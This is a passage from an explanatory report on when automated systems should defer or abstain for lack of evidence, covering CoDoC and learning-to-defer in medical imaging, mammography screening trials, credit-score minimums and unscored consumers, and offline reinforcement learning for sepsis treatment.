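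For tuberculosis, the researchers used chest X-rays from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, half for training and half for testing, to decide who needed a laboratory test. CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems. It cleared 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points more of the people without tuberculosis, while sending one in every three or four cases to a human reader. It did not improve the two best systems. To check whether a better rule would help, the researchers allowed CoDoC up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the test cases themselves. Even with that unfair advantage, it barely improved on the AI alone. A clinic with one of those two systems would gain no accuracy by paying radiologists to read the cases with doubtful scores.

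CoDoC can also adapt an AI to a new population. When Dvijotham and colleagues applied the British-tested AI at a US screening centre, its accuracy fell. They then tuned CoDoC on 8,783 local examinations. The combined system recalled 96 women per 1,000, compared with 127 for a single radiologist, and found as many cancers. Tuning works for a change that affects many patients and shows up in local records, but it does not protect an individual with an unfamiliar condition, because CoDoC uses only the AI's confidence score, which can be high for unfamiliar images.

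All these results come from replaying old cases, in settings that Google DeepMind (2023) calls hypothetical. The clinicians had read the images without a computer first picking out the difficult ones.

### When the clinician is worse than an unsure AI

CoDoC applies "learning to defer", an idea that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) named in *Predict Responsibly*. They replace Chow's fixed penalty for rejecting a case with the expected loss of whoever receives it, because somebody still has to decide and may get it wrong. In their example, a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment should make the prediction despite its uncertainty if the doctor is even worse at it.

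Let p be the probability that the AI is right about a case and q the probability that the clinician is. An error costs e, and asking the clinician costs c. Deferring is better when

(1 − q) × e + c < (1 − p) × e, which means q − p > c/e.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove the version in which asking carries no penalty and all errors are equally bad: the system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. If the clinician never makes a mistake, q is 1 and the formula reduces to Chow's, with c as the penalty for a rejection.

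Suppose the AI is 70% sure of a diagnosis, and clinicians are right about only 60% of such cases. If an error counts as a loss of 10 and a clinician's reading as a loss of 0.5, the expected loss is 3 when the AI decides and 4.5 when it defers (4 for errors plus 0.5 for the reading). A fixed rule of deferring whenever the AI is less than 90% sure would send all these cases to clinicians, resulting in about 400 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 300.

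The clinician would not even be useful as a second opinion here if there are only two possible diagnoses and the AI and clinician make their mistakes independently. When they disagreed, the AI would still be right 61% of the time, so its decision should stand. In other cases, the AI should defer even though it is much surer. If it is 90% sure but clinicians are right 98% of the time, the AI's expected loss is 1 and the clinician's is 0.2 plus 0.5, or 0.7.

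A developer can build this comparison into training. Mozannar and Sontag add an extra output, "defer", to a network with one output for each diagnosis. Training on a case raises the output for the correct diagnosis, and also raises "defer" if the expert got that case right. With enough data, the outputs become proportional to the chance that each diagnosis is correct and the chance that the expert is right. In the example, these chances are 0.7 and 0.3 for the two diagnoses and 0.6 for the expert. Scaled to add up to 1, the outputs are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, so the network gives the likelier diagnosis instead of deferring.

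Training the part that predicts together with the part that decides when to defer matters most when a model is too simple to learn everything. Mozannar and Sontag describe an expert who is perfect on the larger of two groups of patients. A simple model trained on all the patients may do badly on both groups. If it learns to defer the larger group to the expert, it only has to learn the smaller one.

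Either way, the rule depends on q for that kind of case. A clinician's overall accuracy is a poor guide to q because images that confuse an AI often confuse people too. Estimating q by group can also reveal where deferring would be unfair. Madras and colleagues point out that if doctors' decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases.

### How people do on the cases they receive

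Most tests of deferral, including CoDoC's, take q from old records and so assume that people decide a deferred case as they would have without AI. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether an animal was present. Their AI deferred about 1% of the photographs, which would cut the human work from about 300 hours a month to three.

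Each of 198 people recruited online judged 80 deferred photographs. With no information about the AI, they were right 58.4% of the time. When they were told that the AI had deferred, accuracy rose to 61.9%, perhaps because they expected a hard picture and looked more carefully. Showing the AI's guess reduced accuracy. On photographs that the AI had got wrong, people who saw only its guess were right 41.9% of the time, which is below chance.

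Volunteers who labelled the whole collection had been right about 96% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because they were different people, and Bondi and colleagues chose the 80 photographs so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Still, using 96% as q for the deferred cases would have badly overestimated the benefit of deferring. Even when people did not see the AI's guess, they were less accurate on the photographs it misclassified (50.5%) than on the others (66.3%).

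In a medical experiment, telling clinicians that an AI had deferred to them led to more missed treatments. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 US clinicians to treat patients described in written cases based on real ones. Each patient had severe breathing problems, which could come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. The AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. For half the clinicians, the researchers hid the AI's wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones to make the filter realistic, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead.

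| On the predictions the filter would hide | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician without AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although all of them had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Clinicians may also have focused on the conditions with visible predictions. That could explain the contrast with the Serengeti study, where each photograph involved only one question. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience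 might therefore solve the problem, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older people, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally.

The difference between 62% and 55% was not statistically significant, but if it is real, it is large enough to reverse a decision about deferring. Suppose an AI is right about 58% of some set of treatment decisions. A hospital would defer those decisions if it used the accuracy of clinicians working alone (62%), but would leave them to the AI if it used clinicians' accuracy after a deferral message (55%). A hospital should therefore measure q with the message its staff will see and the workload they will have, since overloaded reviewers may do worse.

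### Breast screening in Germany and Sweden

Two large studies have tested versions of this division of labour on real patients. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal. In the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it raised an alert if a radiologist had judged the examination normal. It gave no result for the rest. Two radiologists still read every woman's examination.

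With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups differed from the start, and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Radiologists found 204 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group after accepting an AI alert.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. In the AI group, radiologists had recalled 1,905 women despite a normal tag, and 20 of them had cancer. Leaving the normal-tagged examinations unread would have missed those 20 cancers, about one for every 7,700 normal tags, and spared the other 1,885 women a recall.

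That count may be too low, because a normal tag can affect how radiologists read the examination. They spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 on the others. In the control group, where they could not see the tags, they found one cancer for every 4,300 examinations that the AI had rated normal. The gap between the two cancer counts could be due to chance or to how radiologists chose when to use the AI, but a tag that made them less alert would also produce it.

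Sweden's MASAI trial assigned women at random, which makes its comparison more reliable. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. A radiologist therefore read every mammogram, and the score determined whether a second one read it too. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and cancer detection rose by 29%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

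The trial mainly measured interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. HealthDay (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, among 105,934 women. That is roughly 82 cases against 93, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial is good evidence that the AI-supported method misses no more cancers than two readers do, but weak evidence that it misses fewer. Lund University notes that the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the threshold.

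A Dutch study goes further by letting the AI decide alone when it is confident. As Healthcare in Europe describes the rule, the AI clears a woman if it is confident that her chance of cancer is low, recalls her if it is confident that the chance is high, and leaves all other examinations to two radiologists. Radiologists would still read about 62% of examinations. In a 2025 press release from RSNA, a radiology society, one of the researchers predicts that some women will eventually go home without a radiologist having seen their mammogram, but says "we're not there yet."

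Any such programme has to keep its threshold suited to local patients and equipment. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a trial at 12 London screening sites, which did not affect anyone's care, in which researchers monitored the recall rate and adjusted the AI's cut-off to suit each setting. A clinic can measure its recall rate within weeks, but that rate doesn't show whether the women the clinic cleared were healthy. Finding that out took 39 months of follow-up in the British test data behind CoDoC.

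## Credit applicants with too little history to score

A lender that turns down an applicant rarely learns whether they would have repaid, whereas a clinic can eventually find out whether a woman it cleared had cancer. Turning down applicants because they have too little credit history can therefore prevent the lender from gathering the evidence it lacks.

US lenders commonly judge applicants by a credit score, a three-digit number that predicts how likely a person is to default. Three credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) keep files on people's loans and card accounts, and a scoring company's formula turns each file into a score. If a file contains too little information, the formula returns no score.

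### Six months of history, or one

FICO scores are the most widely used credit scores. According to myFICO's *What are the minimum requirements for a FICO® Score?*, to receive a score, a credit file needs at least one account opened six or more months ago, at least one account reported to the bureau in the past six months, and no sign that the person has died. A single credit card can meet the first two conditions.

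The first condition requires a minimum amount of evidence, and the second limits how old it can be. The insurers' standard of 1,082 claims had no age limit. FICO argues that without the first condition, people could get a score before making any payments, and that sparse or outdated files predict repayment less reliably.

VantageScore, a rival that the three bureaus license to lenders, accepts just one month of history and considers rent, utility and phone payments. The counts in the next table come from VantageScore's *Credit Scoring and Financial Inclusion* (2021), which compares its latest model with conventional ones that apply the six-month rules.

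| What the file contains | Conventional score | VantageScore 4.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only accounts less than six months old | No | Yes | 2 million |
| Nothing new in the past six months | No | Yes | 24 million |
| No accounts, only items such as collections and public records | No | Yes | 11 million |

When an applicant has no score, a lender can refuse the loan, have an employee review the applicant's rent receipts and bank statements, or offer a more expensive loan. VantageScore says people without scores are left with no credit or with high fees and interest rates. It has a product to sell, but its claim is plausible because an automated system that requires a score will treat a missing one as a failure. A lender's fallback, unlike an insurer's, is often to refuse, so an applicant who can't be assessed is often treated much like one who has been assessed and rejected.

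### How many people have no score

In 2015, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated that 25.9 million American adults had no credit record in 2010. Kambara (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB’s credit invisibles estimate*, lowers that figure to 13.5 million. The original sample had left out files that contained only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts.

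| Share of US adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| File too old to score | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| File with too little to score | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Scored | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The correction barely changed the share of adults without a score in 2010, which went from 19.3% to 18.5%. It mostly reclassified people from having no file to having a file that the formula would not score. By 2020, about 7 million adults had no file and another 25 million had an unscored one. These groups need different remedies, because people with no file need a first account, while those with a dormant file already have a history that the scoring company has decided not to use. Kambara's counts depend on one commercial model with a fairly narrow definition of a scorable file, and they don't yet include a new breakdown by race or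 income.

FICO counts 16.2 million dormant files and doubts that scoring them would help many people. About 7.4 million belong to people who mostly repaid well and then stopped borrowing. Their median age is 73, and few of them apply for credit. The other 8.8 million belong to people who appear to have lost access to credit after financial trouble, and FICO estimates that 94% of them would score 620 or lower.

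The New York Fed, which sells neither score, found something similar when it switched its statistics to VantageScore 4.0. Haughwout, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Methodology Update* that the new score covers about 33 million more people than the Equifax score it replaced, and that 83% of them score below 660. That leaves about 5.6 million at 660 or above. Lowering the evidence threshold would therefore do little at first for most unscored people, but it could matter a great deal to several million.

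### Why scores are less precise for some applicants

A credit file can meet the minimum for a score and still be poor evidence. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used TransUnion records of 50 million people from 2009 to 2017, linked to property records and marketing data. They used names and addresses to infer whether people belonged to an ethnic or racial minority, and relied on TransUnion's estimates of income. They measured how well an applicant's VantageScore 3.0 at the time of a mortgage application predicted serious default over the next two years.

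Applicants who were refused a mortgage had no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether they fell 90 days behind on other debts, such as a credit card or car loan. About 91% of refused applicants had some credit account to check, but the method can't assess people with none. It is also a rough substitute, since only 35% of the approved borrowers who fell behind on a mortgage also had a serious default elsewhere.

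They measured the score's accuracy by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults. The AUROC was 0.805 for minority applicants, 7% lower than the 0.863 for others. For the poorest quarter of applicants it was 0.787, 9% lower than the 0.868 for the rest. Those percentages understate the gap, because random guessing already gets 0.5. Measured by its improvement over guessing, the score was 16% less informative for minority applicants and 22% less informative for the poorest quarter.

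Model bias explains almost none of the gap between minority and other applicants. To test whether a formula fitted mainly to the majority works poorly for everyone else, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 items from each file. The gap was 0.047 with their strongest model, 0.048 when they trained a separate model for each group, and 0.046 when they gave both groups equal influence in training.

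Better modelling may still be worthwhile. The same model raised the AUROC for minority applicants from 0.774 to 0.840 on the test data, higher than VantageScore's 0.829 for everyone else. Some of that advantage probably comes from fitting the model to exactly the population and outcome in the test.

The files themselves account for about half the gap, 46% for minority applicants and 53% for low-income ones. These figures combine the effects of thin files, past defaults and a narrow mix of accounts, which Blattner and Nelson do not separate, though people often attribute the whole effect to thin files. A rough recalculation from their table of nine kinds of file suggests that thinness alone accounts for about a tenth of the gap, and past defaults for between a fifth and two-fifths. This may understate the effect of thinness, because they call a file thin if it has fewer than nine accounts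 or less than ten years of history, which groups new borrowers with people who have borrowed for years. With finer groupings, the AUROC rises from 0.72 for people with one or two accounts to 0.85 for those with 10 to 14.

Most of the unexplained half concerns people with no past default. Their first default may be harder to predict because their incomes are less stable. If so, a longer credit history would not help much.

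Blattner and Nelson also modelled a lender that combines an applicant's score and other information with a group average, much as an insurer combines a customer's short record with the average for their class. If the group average falls below the lender's cut-off, noisy evidence makes the lender more likely to refuse good applicants, because its estimates of them move towards that average. In the model, making scores as precise for minority applicants as for others would raise their approval rate from 37.4% to 45.4%, closing about half the gap. The same change would raise approvals for low-income applicants by only 0.8 percentage points, so the paper's headline claim that better precision could halve disparities in approval holds only for minority applicants.

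### Rent, phone bills and bank records

When a credit file is dormant, waiting another year adds no evidence, but a record of rent payments might. The rivals agree on this. FICO recommends adding phone, utility and bank-account data for people who have recovered from financial trouble, because their old credit files cannot show the recovery.

There is little independent evidence that adding data such as rent payments helps. PYMNTS's *VantageScore Unveils Credit-Scoring Model That Includes Alternative Open Banking Data* reports an improvement in prediction of "up to 10%" over VantageScore 4.0. That figure is the best case for the company's own product, and it doesn't show how much applicants with thin files gain. When Blattner and Nelson added payday-loan records, which traditional bureaus often lack, the gap between groups did not narrow. But payday loans are only one kind of extra data,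 and people who use them have often already missed payments on ordinary credit, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from rent data.

New data also brings new errors. A tenant who pays on time gets no benefit if the landlord doesn't report it. Another might look like a defaulter after withholding rent over a broken boiler or sharing a lease with somebody who pays late. An overdraft can reflect when payday falls more than unwillingness to repay.

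The loss of privacy is also unequal. A bank statement can reveal a person's medical bills, religious donations and whereabouts. An applicant with a thin file may have to disclose all this to get the same loan that someone with a long credit history can get without sharing it. Sharing is voluntary in principle, but once most thin-file applicants with healthy accounts agree to it, a lender may start to treat a refusal as a bad sign.

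### When trial loans are worth their losses

Blattner and Nelson warn of "credit score hysteresis", in which people with poor access to credit build up poor files, which restrict their access again. A lender can break the cycle by making some loans that look unprofitable, to see who repays.

Suppose a lender earns $100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $600 on a default. It breaks even if one borrower in seven defaults. A new group of applicants has no credit files, and the lender thinks there is an 80% chance that their default rate is 20% and a 20% chance that it is 10%. At the higher rate it would lose an average of $40 a loan, and at the lower rate it would gain $30. Its expected loss is $26 a loan, so it refuses everybody and learns nothing more about their default rate.

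Now suppose it lends to 100 of these applicants, chosen at random.

1. The expected cost is 100 × $26, or $2,600.
2. The lender then opens lending to the rest of the group if no more than 12 of the 100 default. With more defaults than that, lending would still look unprofitable.
3. If the true default rate is 10%, the group passes this test about 80% of the time. If it is 20%, the group passes about 2.5% of the time.
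4. The expected gain for each later applicant is 0.2 × 0.80 × $30 − 0.8 × 0.025 × $40, or about $4.

The trial pays for itself if the lender expects more than about 650 later applicants. With 10,000, the lender spends $2,600 to gain about $40,000. But a trial of fewer than 15 loans is a pure loss, because the lender would still refuse the rest of the group even if every borrower repaid, just as one trial parcel could not change the courier's decision.

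The trial also has effects that don't appear in the lender's accounts. About 18 of the 100 borrowers would be expected to default, leaving them with worse credit files than before. Borrowers who repay gain a record that rival lenders can see, so the lender that paid for the trial may lose its best new customers to them. That gives each lender a reason to wait for another to run a trial first.

US regulators have accidentally produced something like trial loans. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, they periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks lend more just before an examination. Blattner and Nelson used the extra refinancing loans to estimate the risk of borrowers whom banks would otherwise have narrowly refused. Among minority borrowers, 6.9% of these marginal borrowers defaulted, compared with 5.5% of all those approved. For other borrowers, the figures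 were 6.3% and 4.2%. These loans provide evidence about risk near the banks' cut-off, but almost none about applicants far below it or with no credit file.

### One threshold, unequal groups

FICO's minimum excludes far more people in some areas than in others, even though income and location aren't among its criteria. According to VantageScore, adults whom only its model can score make up 10.7% of the population in Minnesota and 20.4% in West Virginia. In some disadvantaged urban areas, one adult in three cannot get a conventional score. Lowering the minimum also helps some groups more than others. Among people who gain a score, 38% of white consumers reach 620 or higher, compared with 24% of African Americans.

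Having a model abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold can also widen the gap in errors between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Overall accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more. On one text task, when a model answered half the cases instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On a task of judging hair colour from photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

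This happens when a model has learned a shortcut that fails for one group. For example, a model can learn to detect fluid around the lung partly from the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these may be the patients nobody has diagnosed. Abstaining on doubtful cases doesn't remove these errors, because the model can make them with high confidence.

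The next table uses 9,000 invented applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B to show how an average can hide the problem. In group A, the system withholds 80% of its wrong answers and 21% to 22% of its correct ones.

In group B, it withholds only a third of its errors and 57% of its correct answers.

| | Error rate if it answers everyone | Share it answers | Error rate on those |
|---|---|---|---|
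| Group A | 10% | 72% | 2.8% |
| Group B | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Everyone | 12% | 70% | 5.4% |

When the system abstains, members of group B get fewer answers than before, and those answers are wrong more often. A lender would miss this if it looked only at the bottom row, where errors fall by more than half.

Jones and colleagues partly remedied this by training the model to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstentions. Abstaining then improved accuracy for each group. But this training requires knowing each person's group, and Blattner and Nelson point out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids using data such as minority status to build credit models. None of the five datasets Jones and colleagues used involved lending, so the size of the effect there is also unclear.

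### Two scores for one mortgage

The evidence an American needs to get a mortgage now depends partly on which credit score the lender orders. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, had relied on Classic FICO, an older score, since the late 1990s. In July 2025, their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, announced that it would also allow VantageScore 4.0. The rollout began with 21 approved lenders, according to MBA Newslink's *FHFA, HUD Announce Next Steps for VantageScore 4.0, FICO 10T Adoption*.

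*FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) reports that the Federal Housing Finance Agency opened VantageScore 4.0 to all lenders in September 2026, and that 37% of conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting software that month included a VantageScore 4.0 score. A newer FICO score, 10T, is due to reach all lenders in September 2028. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, will accept both new scores from January 2027.

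FICO's *Getting More Americans Into Homes Is the Goal* argues that the lower minimum hardly matters for mortgages, because only 1,388 of nearly two million recent loans went to borrowers without a Classic FICO score. But lenders made those loans under rules built around that score, so the count cannot show how many unscored people applied, or would have applied if they had expected to be considered fairly.

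The same gap weakens the comparison of the two new scores in Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026). FICO commissioned the analysis and cites it as showing that 10T predicts better. Past mortgages include very few borrowers without a Classic FICO score, so they are a poor test of how either model handles the people the old minimum excluded. VantageScore says the people it newly scores miss their first payment about as often as others do, but that comparison also covers only people who got a loan.

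Letting lenders choose between scores also lets them pick the higher one, which tends to overstate the borrower's credit. An executive at a large mortgage lender told Once's publication of borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, a difference that can save them thousands of dollars. If both scores are right on average and their errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, a lender that always submits the higher one will overstate its borrowers' scores by about 11 points when the errors are independent, or about 5 when they have a correlation of 0.8. FICO says that the pilot subtracted 20 points from every VantageScore to put the two on the same footing. A fixed subtraction can correct an average difference between the scales, but not the effect of picking the higher score, which is largest for the borrowers on whom the two models disagree most. Fannie Mae and Freddie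 Mac could avoid the problem by making each lender commit to one score before seeing either.

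## Treatment rules learned from hospital records with few examples

A hospital's records show how patients fared on the treatments they received, but not how they would have fared on others. Developers of software that recommends treatments often have only these records to work from, because letting a program try out doses on patients would be dangerous.

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions that leads to a good final result, usually by letting it try actions and see what follows. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed set of past decisions and results, and cannot try actions itself. The result of training is a policy, a rule that picks an action for every situation.

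The AI Clinician, published in 2018 by a team at Imperial College London and several American institutions, is a prominent system for recommending sepsis treatment. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, present it as a demonstration that reinforcement learning can produce useful treatment recommendations from intensive care data. Every four hours, it recommends one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, which gives 25 possible treatments. The developers sorted patients' readings into 750 states, estimated from records how each treatment moved patients between states, and calculated which treatments were most likely to lead to survival.

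The training records covered about 13,700 patients with at most 18 four-hour periods each, so the 18,750 combinations of state and treatment had at most 13 records each on average, and those with treatments that doctors seldom chose had far fewer. The developers therefore limited the policy to treatments that doctors gave fairly often, and excluded transitions that appeared fewer than five times.

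The developers then estimated how the policy would have performed on 79,073 other admissions. On a scale from −100 (every patient dies) to 100 (every patient survives), the policy scored 84.5 and the doctors scored 56.9. Taken literally, 84.5 implies a death rate of about 8% at most, half the actual rate of 16.4%. The developers noted that attempts to find new treatments for sepsis had failed for more than a decade. It would therefore be very surprising if adjusting two existing treatments produced such a large gain.

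### Why a learned policy favours rare treatments

Suppose doctors gave drug A 400 times, with an average outcome of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and drug B three times, with an average of 1.0. A program that compares the averages picks B. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a margin of error that holds for any outcomes between 0 and 1. At 95% confidence, the margin for n records is

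√(ln 40 / 2n), which is about 0.07 for drug A and 0.78 for drug B.

Drug A's true average is therefore probably between 0.63 and 0.77, while drug B's could be anywhere from 0.22 to 1. A cautious program compares the lower ends of these ranges and picks drug A.

There are also many rare treatments, which makes it more likely that at least one will look good by chance. Suppose ten rare drugs each save 60% of patients, and each has been given to three patients. Any one drug has a 22% chance that all three survive. The chance that at least one of the ten has a perfect record is 91%, so the naive program would usually prefer an inferior drug to A.

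Someone who began by treating every survival rate as equally likely would estimate B's rate at 0.80 after three survivors, and would be right to choose B for a single patient. But doctors may have had good reasons to avoid B. If rare drugs typically save about 60% of patients, with true rates following a Beta(12, 8) distribution, three survivors raise the estimate for B only to 0.65, and A is the better choice. The right choice depends on what is known about rare treatments in general, just as an insurer's estimate for a small employer depends on the employer's class.

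Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, show how missing examples can distort a sepsis policy. Their group, which included several of the AI Clinician's developers, trained similar models on patients from the same Boston hospital database. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The models had no records of very sick patients who went untreated, so they rated a rarely tried option as possibly better than treatments with poor results.

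### How 3,855 patients become 25

The same shortage makes it hard to tell whether a policy is good. Researchers usually reweight past patients' records to resemble those the policy would have produced. For each decision, they divide the policy's probability of choosing the treatment the patient received by the doctors' probability of choosing it, then multiply these ratios over the patient's stay. If the policy recommends only one treatment at each decision, a single mismatch with what the patient received reduces that patient's weight to zero.

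If doctors choose the recommended treatment 70% of the time, the chance that they choose it for all 13 decisions in an average stay in these data is 0.7¹³, or about 1%. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test set, but on average only 25 had any weight, which is the effective sample size. With 25 patients, the Hoeffding margin on a survival rate is 27 percentage points.

The 25 patients were also atypical, with stays averaging 3.7 periods instead of 13. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment, the effective sample size was only 167. On one measure, a policy of never giving either drug seemed to beat all the others, because the only patients it counted were those well enough to need neither drug.

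The AI Clinician's developers tried to keep more patients in the calculation by assuming that the policy would follow its recommendation 99% of the time and choose another treatment 1% of the time, so that no patient's weight would fall to zero. But if the 1% is split equally among the other 24 treatments, each mismatch still gives a patient only about 1/2,400 of the weight that a match would, other things being equal.

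The developers also reported that deaths were lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own policy, for random treatment, and for no treatment. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so a policy that mostly recommends small doses will be closer to the doses that survivors received.

More records do not solve this problem. Suppose a drug raises survival from 50% to 60% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 300 severe and 100 mild patients, and withhold it from 100 severe and 300 mild ones. Survival is then 69% with the drug and 80% without it, so the drug looks harmful even though it improves survival in both severe and mild cases. Requiring a minimum number of patients would not prevent this error, because each group already has 400 and a minimum protects only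 against chance. To correct for severity, the records must include it, and the program's description of each patient must preserve it.

That description can be fragile. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states five times from different random starting points, the later policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices. A developer can run this check without new patients, and a result that low is a good reason to withhold the recommendations.

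### Copying current practice below a minimum count

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, propose a method that, in a hospital, would fall back on current practice wherever the records are thin.

1. Count how often doctors gave each treatment to patients in each state.
2. Mark every combination of state and treatment with fewer records than a set threshold.
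3. For each marked treatment, keep the share of patients to whom doctors gave it.
4. Give the rest of the patients in that state the treatment with the best estimated result among those that meet the threshold.
5. Recalculate the estimates, because later decisions have changed, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

The next table applies a threshold of 10 to the earlier example, with a third drug added.

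| Drug | Times given | Average outcome | Doctors' share | Share under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.70 | 66.3% | 99.5% |
| B | 3 | 1.00 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| C | 200 | 0.60 | 33.2% | 0% |

The new policy moves patients from C to A, where the evidence is strong, and keeps the share of patients who receive B the same. A hospital would not choose one patient in 200 at random to receive B. It could let the doctor decide who receives it, which would make the method a form of deferring.

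Laroche and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks. In one, a program had to cross a grid of 25 squares where its moves sometimes went wrong. A naive program usually did better than the existing policy, but its worst 1% of runs were disastrous, sometimes even with a lot of data. Even a large dataset could contain only one or two examples of actions the existing policy rarely took, and the program favored some of these actions because the few examples had turned out well by chance. With a suitable threshold, even the new method's worst runs did at least as well as the existing policy.

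### Ten records or seventeen billion

The method comes with a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's average result will be no more than ζ below that of current practice. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, rearrange it to give the number of records that each combination needs before the program may depart from current practice:

N = 32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)

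Here S is the number of states, A is the number of treatments, and V is the largest possible size of the total result. The discount factor γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, so when γ is near 1, distant results matter almost as much as immediate ones. Halving the permitted shortfall quadruples the count, and raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the count by 25.

The AI Clinician has 750 states (S), 25 treatments (A) and a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. With V set to 1, results run from −1 for death to 1 for survival. For 90% confidence that the shortfall is at most 0.1, or roughly five percentage points of survival, the formula requires about 17 billion records for each combination of state and treatment, but the training data had an average of at most 13.

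The count is so high partly because the formula allows for any state leading to any other. Wienhöft and colleagues reduce it by treating a step with many possible results as a chain of steps with two possible results each, so the count grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. Even so, a problem with 100 states and four actions needs more than 10 million records per combination, which they call "infeasible in practice". *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) proves a guarantee that depends only on the combinations that meet the threshold, which helps when doctors use few of the available treatments.

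In experiments, researchers treat the threshold as an adjustable setting. Laroche and colleagues mostly used values between 5 and 20, far below even the 1,082 claims that insurers required. In a simulated helicopter task, thresholds of 8 or more improved on the existing policy even in the worst tenth of runs. But with a threshold of 10 on the 25-square grid, the formula guarantees only that the result will be no more than about 180 below the existing policy's. That guarantee is useless because no result can exceed 1, so the evidence for a threshold of 10 is that it worked in simulations. To rely on that evidence, a hospital would need to show that its patients resemble a simulation in the ways that matter.

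A threshold can also be a share of the data, as in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020). In the AI Clinician's training data, ten records would be about 0.004% of all decisions. If the hospital doubled its records and kept that share, the threshold would rise to 20 records for each combination, although ten would be as informative as before. A count is easier to justify because it determines the margin of error.

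A sharp cut-off at ten records treats nine as worthless and ten as sufficient. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) proposes a gradual version that mixes current practice with the program's preferred action, as an insurer combines a customer's short claims record with the average for similar customers. But *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) shows that the method's guarantee depends on an assumption that does not hold in general.

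### Lowering the estimates for rare treatments

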